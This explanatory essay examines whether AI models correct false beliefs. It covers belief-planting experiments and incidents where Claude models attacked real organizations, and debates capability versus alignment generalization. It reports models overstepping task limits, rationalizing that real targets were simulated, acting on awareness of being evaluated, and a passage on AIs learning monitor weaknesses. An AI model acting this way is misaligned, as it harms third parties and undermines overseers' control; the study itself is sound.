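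Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken false beliefs in a model tested by Slocum and colleagues. They planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling it to imagine that it had a full working day. In one case, the model noted that the common advice was to bake cakes at 350°F, compared this with the planted 450°F, and chose 450°F. The model rarely reversed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning.

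The researchers suspect that training in reasoning doesn't reward models for criticizing their own firm beliefs. But they tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 *tokens* (words and pieces of words), because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself. A current agent can reason usefully for much longer and can look up a recipe. Slocum and colleagues also found some evidence that planting facts through documents works better in larger models, so greater ability alone may not protect a model.

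*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise between stating a false fact in an instruction and training a model on documents about that fact. The researchers trained a model on documents about many false facts, each paired with an instruction stating the fact, so that the model would learn to believe whatever a new instruction told it. This worked better than simply instructing the original model, but the trained model abandoned its beliefs in long arguments more easily than a model trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

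### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also used *probes*, simple formulas that classify statements as true or false based on a model's internal activity. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified a planted claim as true and the real fact as false, even when the claim appeared only in an instruction to the model. Models given the claim this way often dropped it under pressure, so a probe's result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

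For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from true statements. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the false news from after the cutoff and three of the five false reports from before it. Even where a probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

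A false fact can also affect a model's other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on an online forum, reports tests on two small models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. After the smaller model was trained on false baking advice, the probability it assigned to the advice, as measured by a probe, rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average probability for statements that the advice made more likely rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The larger model also learned the advice, with its probability rising from 0.09 to 0.47, but it didn't draw the consequences, and its average for those statements barely moved.

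After training on false facts, the two models' internal activity also differed less between obviously true and obviously false statements. In the larger model, the average gap fell from 0.88 to about 0.73. But training the same model on ordinary mathematics problems lowered the gap to 0.75, so some of the drop may have come from training on an unfamiliar subject.

### From a planted fact to a changed decision

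Evidence from 2026 suggests that some planted facts change models' stated attitudes more than their behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on later tasks. Training on conversations in which someone stated liberal or conservative opinions did affect a later task, which measured gender bias.

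The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the results for smart ovens. Oven software needs a temperature, so a model that believes in 450°F can use that number. A belief about conditions on factory farms doesn't determine what to put on a menu unless the model also values the animals' welfare. Conversations full of opinions may teach a model what to favour as well as what is true. A model that doesn't act on a planted fact may therefore not really believe it, or may believe it but have no goal that depends on it.

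None of these experiments gave the model real-world results that could correct its beliefs. They show how models respond to arguments and reflection, which a capable agent would have to rely on to fix many of its blind spots before they caused failures.

### Mistakes in a model's own work

A model may also know how to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is its own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui compared how well models corrected errors in text from someone else and in their own output. On average, the models missed 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. The figure was 62.8 per cent for tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects.

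Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error often prompted a model to correct it, so the models were able to correct their errors. Tsui attributes their failure to do so unprompted to how few examples they had seen of writers catching their own mistakes. People usually correct their writing before putting it online. A model that imitates such text will tend to continue from a false step as if it were sound. For example, the chatbot that wrongly listed cheeseburgers on the menu might keep offering them.

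Training could also reward a model for not correcting a mistake. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Howe and Carroll report that reinforcement learning produced motivated reasoning. This might happen when an agent earns a reward for finishing a task, but a rule forbids the only method that works. The agent earns nothing if it decides the rule applies and stops, but it earns the reward if it finds an argument that the rule doesn't apply and finishes the task. Unless something penalizes bad arguments of this kind, training will make them more common.

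Such a motive would come from training, whereas in the persona experiments it came from the instructions. An agent working on a long task also has more at stake than a model judging headlines, because some conclusions would mean giving up the task.

### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models encountered strong evidence against Anthropic's claim that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic was testing their cybersecurity skills by asking them to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's computers. A configuration error had given them internet access, and in seven runs they attacked real organizations.

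*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) attributed most of the models' behaviour in these incidents to an honest false belief. The models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, and Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. One model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote early in its run that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, and published the package.

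In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had said. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, meaning they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. It also found the models reckless, because they kept trying to complete the task when doing so might cause harm.

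In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. It did the same for an unreleased research model of similar ability, using the part of the run where that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model |
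|---|---|---|
| Evidence that fresh copies called real | 79% | 66% |
| Evidence that the model called real during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Evidence that it called simulated | 72% | 38% |
| Evidence that it called ambiguous | not listed | 24% |
| Evidence on which it took no position | 27% | 7% |

Mythos 5 could evidently recognize signs of the real internet, but it clearly did so only three times in its run. The comparison with the fresh copies isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked them a direct question, while the original model was busy with its task and also had instructions that gave it good reason to expect a simulation.

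Whether those instructions could justify its conclusion depends on how good simulations can be. Suppose a model starts out 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign that the internet is real is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds that the internet is real by 3⁷ = 2,187, raising the probability to about 69 per cent. But if one simulation in ten is so elaborate that it would produce every such sign, no number of signs can multiply the odds by more than 10, and the probability can't rise above about 1 per cent. If only one simulation in 10,000 is that elaborate, the probability can reach about 91 per cent.

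Mythos 5 came across many real websites and explained them away by concluding that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". An elaborate simulation could account for every failed expectation at once.

The change in its answers over the run is harder to defend. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15 per cent by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, around its 1,400th. The evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime, so a model that was merely cautious about abandoning its instructions should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

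Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing if its actions might do harm. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model took back its admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence about the target.

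### Belief, rationalization or indifference

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation. It may have been rationalizing, adopting whatever conclusion would let it continue. Or it may have been indifferent to whether the internet was real.

If Mythos 5 was acting on a sincere belief that the internet was simulated, changing that belief should have changed its actions. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of cases in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the new evidence. In its original reasoning, it had also remarked five times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Mythos 5 therefore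 seems to have been indifferent to whether the internet was real, though it made none of the five remarks while considering a harmful action.

When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22 per cent of these cases, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So whether the target was real does seem to have affected what the model did, but only once there was no room for doubt.

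A reckless believer might behave the same way. A model could honestly think that the internet might be real and still continue until it was certain, just as a forager can estimate the danger of poison accurately and still accept too much of it. Recklessness would explain why moderate evidence changed the model's statements without changing its actions, but not why the model lowered its estimate when asked to justify itself, which rationalization explains better. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

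Some of the apparent rationalization may have been habit. Like Lee's drone, Mythos 5 may have been guided partly by what it had just been doing. When Anthropic reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in bounds, the model stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases, but it stopped in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The reminder was equally clear in both cases and didn't mention simulations. The model may also have treated its own repeated statements about the simulation as evidence, as Ortega and colleagues' model did with its choice of slot machine.

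When a run becomes too long for a model to read in full, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. After the second such replacement, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in about 40 per cent of its answers, up from almost none. It may have held its conclusion less firmly because it had lost much of its earlier reasoning. But it had acknowledged harm less often after the first replacement, so the pattern is not consistent.

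Anthropic also used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the description indicated that the surroundings were real. In 4 per cent of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". These might reveal a hidden motive, but they are also a fair description of the answers themselves. The tool's descriptions can also include made-up details, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

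The other methods also have weaknesses. A model's written reasoning can leave out some of what influences the model, and its answers changed with the wording of the questions. A restarted run can't fully reproduce the original surroundings, and the model may continue harmful behaviour because the transcript already contains some. Anthropic also relied on other language models to classify most of the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

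### What an outside team found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had a similar incident in its tests in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately provided internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it targeted a programmer who maintained a piece of public software and had nothing to do with the exercise.

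In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated this case in simulation. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add signs that the programmer was a real outsider. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with 16 additions, it continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

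The same split between words and actions appeared in five of the six other models the researchers tested, including two from OpenAI. The split depended partly on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, they found a clear split in just three Claude models. These models seem to have had the right answer available without using it in their work, like the model that used the false law of gravity but could also identify it as false.

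Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for thinking that the programmer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the programmer was an AI. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason and found that Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model they compared. Less capable Claude models gave fewer, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.

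Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the programmer was simulated, which would have allowed Mythos 5 to continue. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the programmer was real. Good reasons are usually available for a true conclusion, so bad reasons tend to support the false one even without a motive. A fairer test would include cases in which the target was simulated but the model could finish its task only if the target was real. If Mythos 5 then wrongly argued that the target was real, a motive would be the best explanation. If it still leaned towards simulation, it would seem to have a general bias towards that conclusion.

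### Models that made different mistakes

The research model took the question more seriously than Mythos 5. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing and debating whether the internet was real, then concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of reruns. When Anthropic later suggested that the model had judged the evidence unfairly, the model at least partly agreed every time, and in 28 per cent of its answers it decided that the internet was real after all.

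Later in its original run, the research model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in July, but when it later restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. The model always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated. So its actions depended on its conclusion, as we would expect if the belief were sincere.

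The task still seems to have influenced that conclusion. When every sign pointed to the real internet, the research model left the real targets alone but always began looking for simulated ones. In another test, Anthropic gave it a penalty-free way to report that the task had become impossible. The model always took this option within four turns if it had only just lost contact with its original target. Once it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it took the option within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

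Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and in 89 per cent of its answers it said that the company was real. But it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and in 75 per cent of its answers it said that it had permission. It seems to have sincerely believed this and never to have checked, though when Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut the share of cases in which it did anything to the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

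An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, also assumed that outside systems belonged to the exercise. It never called them simulated, and it considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the task in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages. It had tried to abandon the exercise after accidentally making it impossible, and tried seven more times later, but a faulty command prevented it from stopping. These attempts make a wish to finish the task a less convincing explanation of its mistake.

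A combination of rationalization and recklessness fits the evidence on Mythos 5 best. Neither sincere belief nor indifference explains why it became more certain under questioning but stopped when Anthropic removed all doubt. The model could have rationalized without secretly knowing the truth. Anthropic found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone, and people who rationalize often don't notice either.

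### An unknown cause and a later decline

Anthropic could not find a single cause. In its training records, it found milder examples of biased reasoning in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. These did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding them.

In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that a website or program was fake. The websites and programs in those tasks were in fact fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption would be correct in almost every training episode, so training would rarely test it.

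Anthropic also trained another version of Mythos 5 on more tasks that rewarded it for accepting a genuine obstacle. In simulated tests of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The lower score supports the view that the bias came partly from a drive to finish, since a model that can earn a reward by admitting it is stuck has less to gain from arguing that the obstacle isn't real. But the extra training could have reduced the bias in some other way. Anthropic had left some early tasks of this kind out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

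Later models did better on the same tests, with Claude Opus 5 averaging about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. The decline wasn't steady, because the earlier Mythos Preview had averaged about 2.4. Several older Claude models had worse averages than Mythos 5, so the company's worst incident did not involve the model with the worst average. Each average came from only 60 runs, which another model graded.

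The newer models may also be better at recognizing a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that recent Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and that models that suspected this generally behaved well. They could not tell how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found signs of such awareness influencing a choice in 43 per cent of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

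METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an assessment for METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they based it solely on Anthropic's August risk report and did not have the access promised for the investigation.

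## Whether uncorrected beliefs weaken the argument about capabilities and alignment

Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real, but it still had the skill to attack them. Defenders of the capabilities-generalize-further argument can make a similar point about most false beliefs that reality never corrects. Their argument requires only that an AI be right where being right gives it power. An AI that could steal a bank's passwords would be just as dangerous if it were wrong about how many planets orbit a faint star.

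This defence relies on weaker premises. False beliefs have to cause failures only when they concern something the AI's success depends on. Learning has to remove enough of these errors to keep the AI competent, but not all of them. The same picture of the world has to be useful for many goals only in the facts that most plans rely on, such as how computers, markets and people work. The premise that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the intended ones isn't about its false beliefs, so they can't refute it directly.

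### Errors that cost no power

The claim that reality corrects the beliefs that matter could easily become true by definition. Suppose a critic points out that the villager who avoids a harmless mushroom never learns that it is harmless, and a defender replies that the belief can't have mattered, or experience would have corrected it. If the defender always answers this way, we learn nothing about the world from the claim.

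A defender can avoid this by deciding which beliefs matter before finding out which ones last. On one such standard, a false belief matters in some range of situations if its holder would achieve more there by believing the truth. By this standard, several of the blind spots matter a good deal. People who avoided every six-legged bee earned 8 points when they could have earned 12. An agent that abandons the better slot machine loses an average of 0.2 coins on every later play. AIXI stays in its room for a reward of 0.2 when it could get 1 outside. None of them discovers its mistake through its usual behaviour, so the claim has exceptions and is not true by definition.

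Reality may still correct most false beliefs that matter. All three learners were wrong about something they had stopped trying, and an agent with varied goals and safe ways to experiment would stop trying fewer things.

Defenders of the argument also have to specify when a belief matters. A mistake about stars that does not hurt a chair-building agent's performance in training may matter in its next job. Since the argument is about new situations, its defenders need the agent to correct such mistakes after training, before they affect its work.

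The remaining errors do less harm when the agent gets a second chance. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which relies on a separate belief that is 95 per cent likely to be true. If one false belief ruins the plan, it works only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If the agent can see that a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success, the plan works about 95 per cent of the time. An agent with many uncorrected false beliefs can therefore still be highly capable at tasks it can retry.

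### Whether training corrects values too

Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares write his 2022 post, defended the contrast between beliefs and values in an online discussion with a commenter called 1a3orn. He argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that made it hard for an AI to learn astrophysics would probably also make it worse at economics, but caring less about human welfare need not make it worse at either.

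Bensinger also argued that developers could give an AI a good model of the world economy without listing every economic fact. They could teach it some basic knowledge and good habits of inference, and let it work out the rest. They can't take this shortcut with values, because reasoning well from a few facts doesn't make an agent want any particular thing.

1a3orn replied that any training signal penalizes errors. If half the training examples reward an AI for doing the right thing, learning the wrong preferences lowers its score just as learning false facts does, so we should expect it to learn to act in ways that people like.

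Bensinger answered with an imaginary AI that its developers want to play Atari games well and to fill the universe with diamonds. He gave three reasons why training would have a weaker hold on the second aim:

- The AI might really want to calculate digits of pi, but believe that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants. It would behave just like an AI that wanted diamonds, so training would not penalize it.
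- Skills come together. Much of what makes an AI better at one Atari game makes it better at others, but none of it makes the AI care more about diamonds.
- Half of the right values doesn't create pressure to acquire the other half. An AI that has come to like carbon atoms gets no closer to wanting diamonds in particular, whereas an AI with half of the useful skills has a reason to want the rest.

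1a3orn disputed the last of these, arguing that an AI that has learned not to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will do badly on training examples about Nazis. As the AI learns the simpler lessons, its remaining mistakes become subtler and the feedback becomes more fine-grained. 1a3orn added that developers control every adjustment that training makes, and that a model learns what to want from the behaviour they reward.

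1a3orn is right about training, which penalises a wrong value whenever it shows in scored behaviour. But this doesn't answer Bensinger's example of an AI that wants digits of pi and behaves faultlessly. It also doesn't help much after training ends. A mistake about the strength of steel can still bring down a bridge, but a successful lie goes uncorrected unless somebody discovers it and can act on it. Another commenter pointed out that reality includes other agents, who may modify or destroy an AI whose goals threaten theirs. This pressure weakens as the AI becomes more powerful or better at hiding its goals.

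The tariff example shows that some beliefs are in the same position as values. A model trained on approval learns whatever its raters like to hear about tariffs, and no failure like a bridge collapse exposes the mistake if the raters are wrong. The more important difference may therefore be between lessons that consequences enforce and lessons that people have to enforce. The first group includes most beliefs about steel. Most values are in the second, along with beliefs whose truth doesn't affect anyone who does the scoring.

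### Judging ideas without an experiment

People can also reject false ideas that no event has tested. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the growth of knowledge into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. People can select ideas by experiment, or by what Byrnes calls *discernment*, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Evolution uses only trial and error, whereas mathematicians built up their subject without computer programs to check their proofs.

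Byrnes thinks science depends heavily on discernment too, because someone has to decide which experiment to run and what the result means. He sees some truth in the objection that subjects without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and macroeconomics, make little progress. Experiments also help scientists who see the truth early convince those who don't, and he suggests that bad philosophy lasts because philosophers lack this way of convincing each other.

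An AI with good discernment could find many of its false beliefs before they caused failures, by noticing that they fit badly with its other beliefs. It could also notice conflicts between its desires, but it would resolve them by its own standards, which may differ from its makers'.

Its discoveries could even make a slightly wrong goal more harmful. Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev gave them a taste for sweet food, and a love of high viewpoints so that they would survey the land. Ev returns today and finds them drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game landscapes indoors. The humans have the same innate tastes, but their knowledge has given them options that Ev never considered.

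Byrnes's 2025 statement that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself is now out of date, as he acknowledged it soon might be. In January 2026, for example, AI systems solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier, and wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Mathematics therefore still offers AI a test that moral philosophy lacks. But a proof-checking program only tests a finished argument. The AI first had to find a promising line of argument among an enormous number of possible ones, which takes something like discernment. Such proofs don't show whether an AI that learned to judge ideas a program can check will judge other ideas equally well.

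### The case that good values are easier

Millidge (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He thinks judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about, so an AI's grasp of human values should carry over to new situations better than its skills.

He gives several kinds of evidence. In training from human feedback, the part that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger model, which suggests that scoring answers is easier than producing them. Checking a mathematical proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. Learning about human values takes a language model almost no extra work, because people write about them constantly. Byrnes illustrates the same view with a plague, which he already knows he is against even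 though he has no idea how to make one.

Soares would probably not find this reassuring. Two years earlier, he had written that a model's skill at answering moral questions is little evidence either way about alignment. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to expect that a smarter chimp would be more willing than a smarter squirrel to give up its hunger once it understood genetic fitness. On this view, Millidge is mostly describing an accurate belief about what people value. An AI that misunderstands people will predict them badly, so reality can correct that belief, but the correction doesn't give the AI any desire to please them.

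Developers could try to connect the two by building an agent that acts on the judgements of a good scoring model. But Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the agent itself, and that an agent may find flaws in the scoring model. Suppose the scoring model gives top marks to one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who tests it on ten plans will almost certainly miss this flaw, but an agent that searches a million harmful plans for top marks will find about a hundred. The scoring model could therefore judge the plans people usually propose very well and still be a poor guide for an agent that searches so widely.

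Millidge also suggests that an AI can handle uncertainty about values by assuming that anything doubtful is bad. This is sensible if the AI can safely do nothing. But the villager treats the mushroom the same way, and an AI that followed this rule would keep any mistaken belief that something harmless was bad. Developers may gladly accept such mistakes, since they mainly make the AI less useful.

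### Skill where feedback is poor

If capability depends on feedback, it may not carry over as well as Bensinger expects either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones, though they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

All three also worked on the study that supplies some of their best evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without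 human help, but the graders firmly rejected both of its papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half its money unspent. In dozens of rounds, an AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. This gives some support to Millidge's view that judging is easier than doing, though the agent was worse at knowing when it had answered its question.

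Poor feedback doesn't explain all of these failures. The agent also ignored a strict limit on the length of its papers, which any program could have checked. The study is limited because it covered only two questions, and its graders had already chosen their own methods and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same faults when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI companies have since released stronger models.

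METR added tasks that require judgement to its latest capability tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result is a difficulty for Millidge's view, since scoring an argument requires judgement rather than action. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also reports that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

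Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmarks with real work by the longest tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long people would need. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. But real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides feedback. For instance, nobody may have explained the background to a task, which makes it hard for a new employee too.

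The strongest evidence on the other side is the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

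Both sets of results could be right, because research can still go twice as fast when people choose the questions and AI does the parts that a program can check. But the results count against a strong version of Bensinger's claim that skills arrive together, since an agent can be an excellent engineer and a poor judge of what its experiments show.

Uneven capability would not necessarily make AI safer. Breaking into computers and making money both give quick feedback, so an AI could become very good at them without having good judgement elsewhere. Deciding whether a new AI has safe goals gives much poorer feedback. If companies relied on AI both to build more powerful systems and to check whether those systems were safe, it might speed up the building more than it improved the checks.

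### When a false belief harms only others

Soares's example of a lesson that lasts is about belief. He wrote that training OpenMind's AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely will "generalize fine", while training it to accept shutdown will fall apart. The 2026 incidents look like evidence against him, because Mythos 5 became more certain that its targets were simulated as evidence grew that they were real.

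Uncorrected beliefs are not a clean test of Soares's prediction, which was about what would happen after an AI's abilities rose sharply enough for it to master fields far from its training. He might say that Mythos 5 had not reached that point. He also remarks that people do impressive things without reasoning especially well by absolute standards. That remark helps defend his prediction, but it also means that an AI could become dangerous while still prone to such false beliefs.

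A version of Mythos 5 with extra training showed less biased reasoning, and so did later models. This fits Soares's view, though the later models may just have been better at recognizing tests. But some less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons than Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't reliably remove biased reasoning.

A deeper problem is that "bad situations" can mean situations that are bad for the AI or bad for others. An AI that convinces itself its plan can't fail will suffer when the plan fails. But the plan may succeed even if the AI has falsely convinced itself that it can't hurt anyone else.

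Suppose an agent gains 10 by completing a task that involves attacking a target, whether the target is real or simulated. The target has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and attacking a real one does 100 units of harm to other people. An agent that counts this harm as its own loss expects 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 from attacking, so it doesn't attack and gets 0. If it could find out for certain whether the target was real, it would attack only a simulated one and expect 0.8 × 10 = 8, so finding out is worth 8 to it. An agent that cares only about the task attacks and gains 10 in either case, so finding out is worth nothing to it and a false belief about the target is idle. If that agent also had to stop whenever it admitted that the target was real, the false belief would be self-serving.

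Agents with different goals therefore need to be right about different things, which limits the premise that one accurate picture of the world serves almost any goal. This doesn't make misalignment less worrying, because an agent with the wrong goal is most likely to stay ignorant of the harm it does to others, which is what a well-meaning agent would most want to know.

### Decisions that come only once

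An AI's mistakes can protect people if they stop it from doing something dangerous. Suppose an AI with a harmful goal would gain 100 by seizing control of a vital system and lose 50 if it tried and failed. It does best to try whenever its chance of success is above one in three.

If an AI's real chance of success is 10 per cent but it believes the chance is 50 per cent, it will try. An AI with accurate beliefs would not, so overconfidence has created a 10 per cent risk. If its real chance is 60 per cent but it believes the chance is 20 per cent, it won't try, so a false belief has removed a 60 per cent risk. The AI can't practise first in either case, because a real attempt would reveal its intentions.

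Developers could encourage the safer mistake by catching and penalizing every attempt in simulation. Like AIXI in its room, the AI might then never test its belief that it would always fail. But a capable AI could correct that belief without making an attempt, by reading about how other systems had escaped detection or by working out the weaknesses of its monitors. Anyone relying on the AI's pessimism would be assuming that it wouldn't correct a mistake it had good reason to correct.

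The same false belief can also make one AI safer and another more dangerous. If an AI wants to seize power but thinks it is being tested, it has a reason to behave well until the test is over. But an AI that only wants to finish its task has less reason to be careful if it thinks its surroundings are simulated. This happened with Mythos 5, whose actions had real victims. Developers who don't know which kind of AI they have can't tell whether they should want it to believe it is in a simulation.

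Good intentions don't remove the danger. An AI that sincerely wanted to wipe out malaria might have to decide whether to release an engineered mosquito that nobody could recall. If success depended on 20 independent beliefs, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 36 per cent, and the AI couldn't try again after a mistake. Following Millidge's rule of assuming the worst, it would leave the mosquito in the laboratory. That would be safer than a mistaken release, but if the mosquito was in fact harmless, people would go on dying of malaria.

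The people who decide whether to release a powerful AI could face a single decision of this kind. Bensinger notes that developers can't train an AI by marking it down for destroying the world, because they would be dead. They also couldn't learn from the disaster that they had been wrong to trust the AI. They can study smaller accidents and run tests, but they have to judge from these how the AI will behave when it has far more power.
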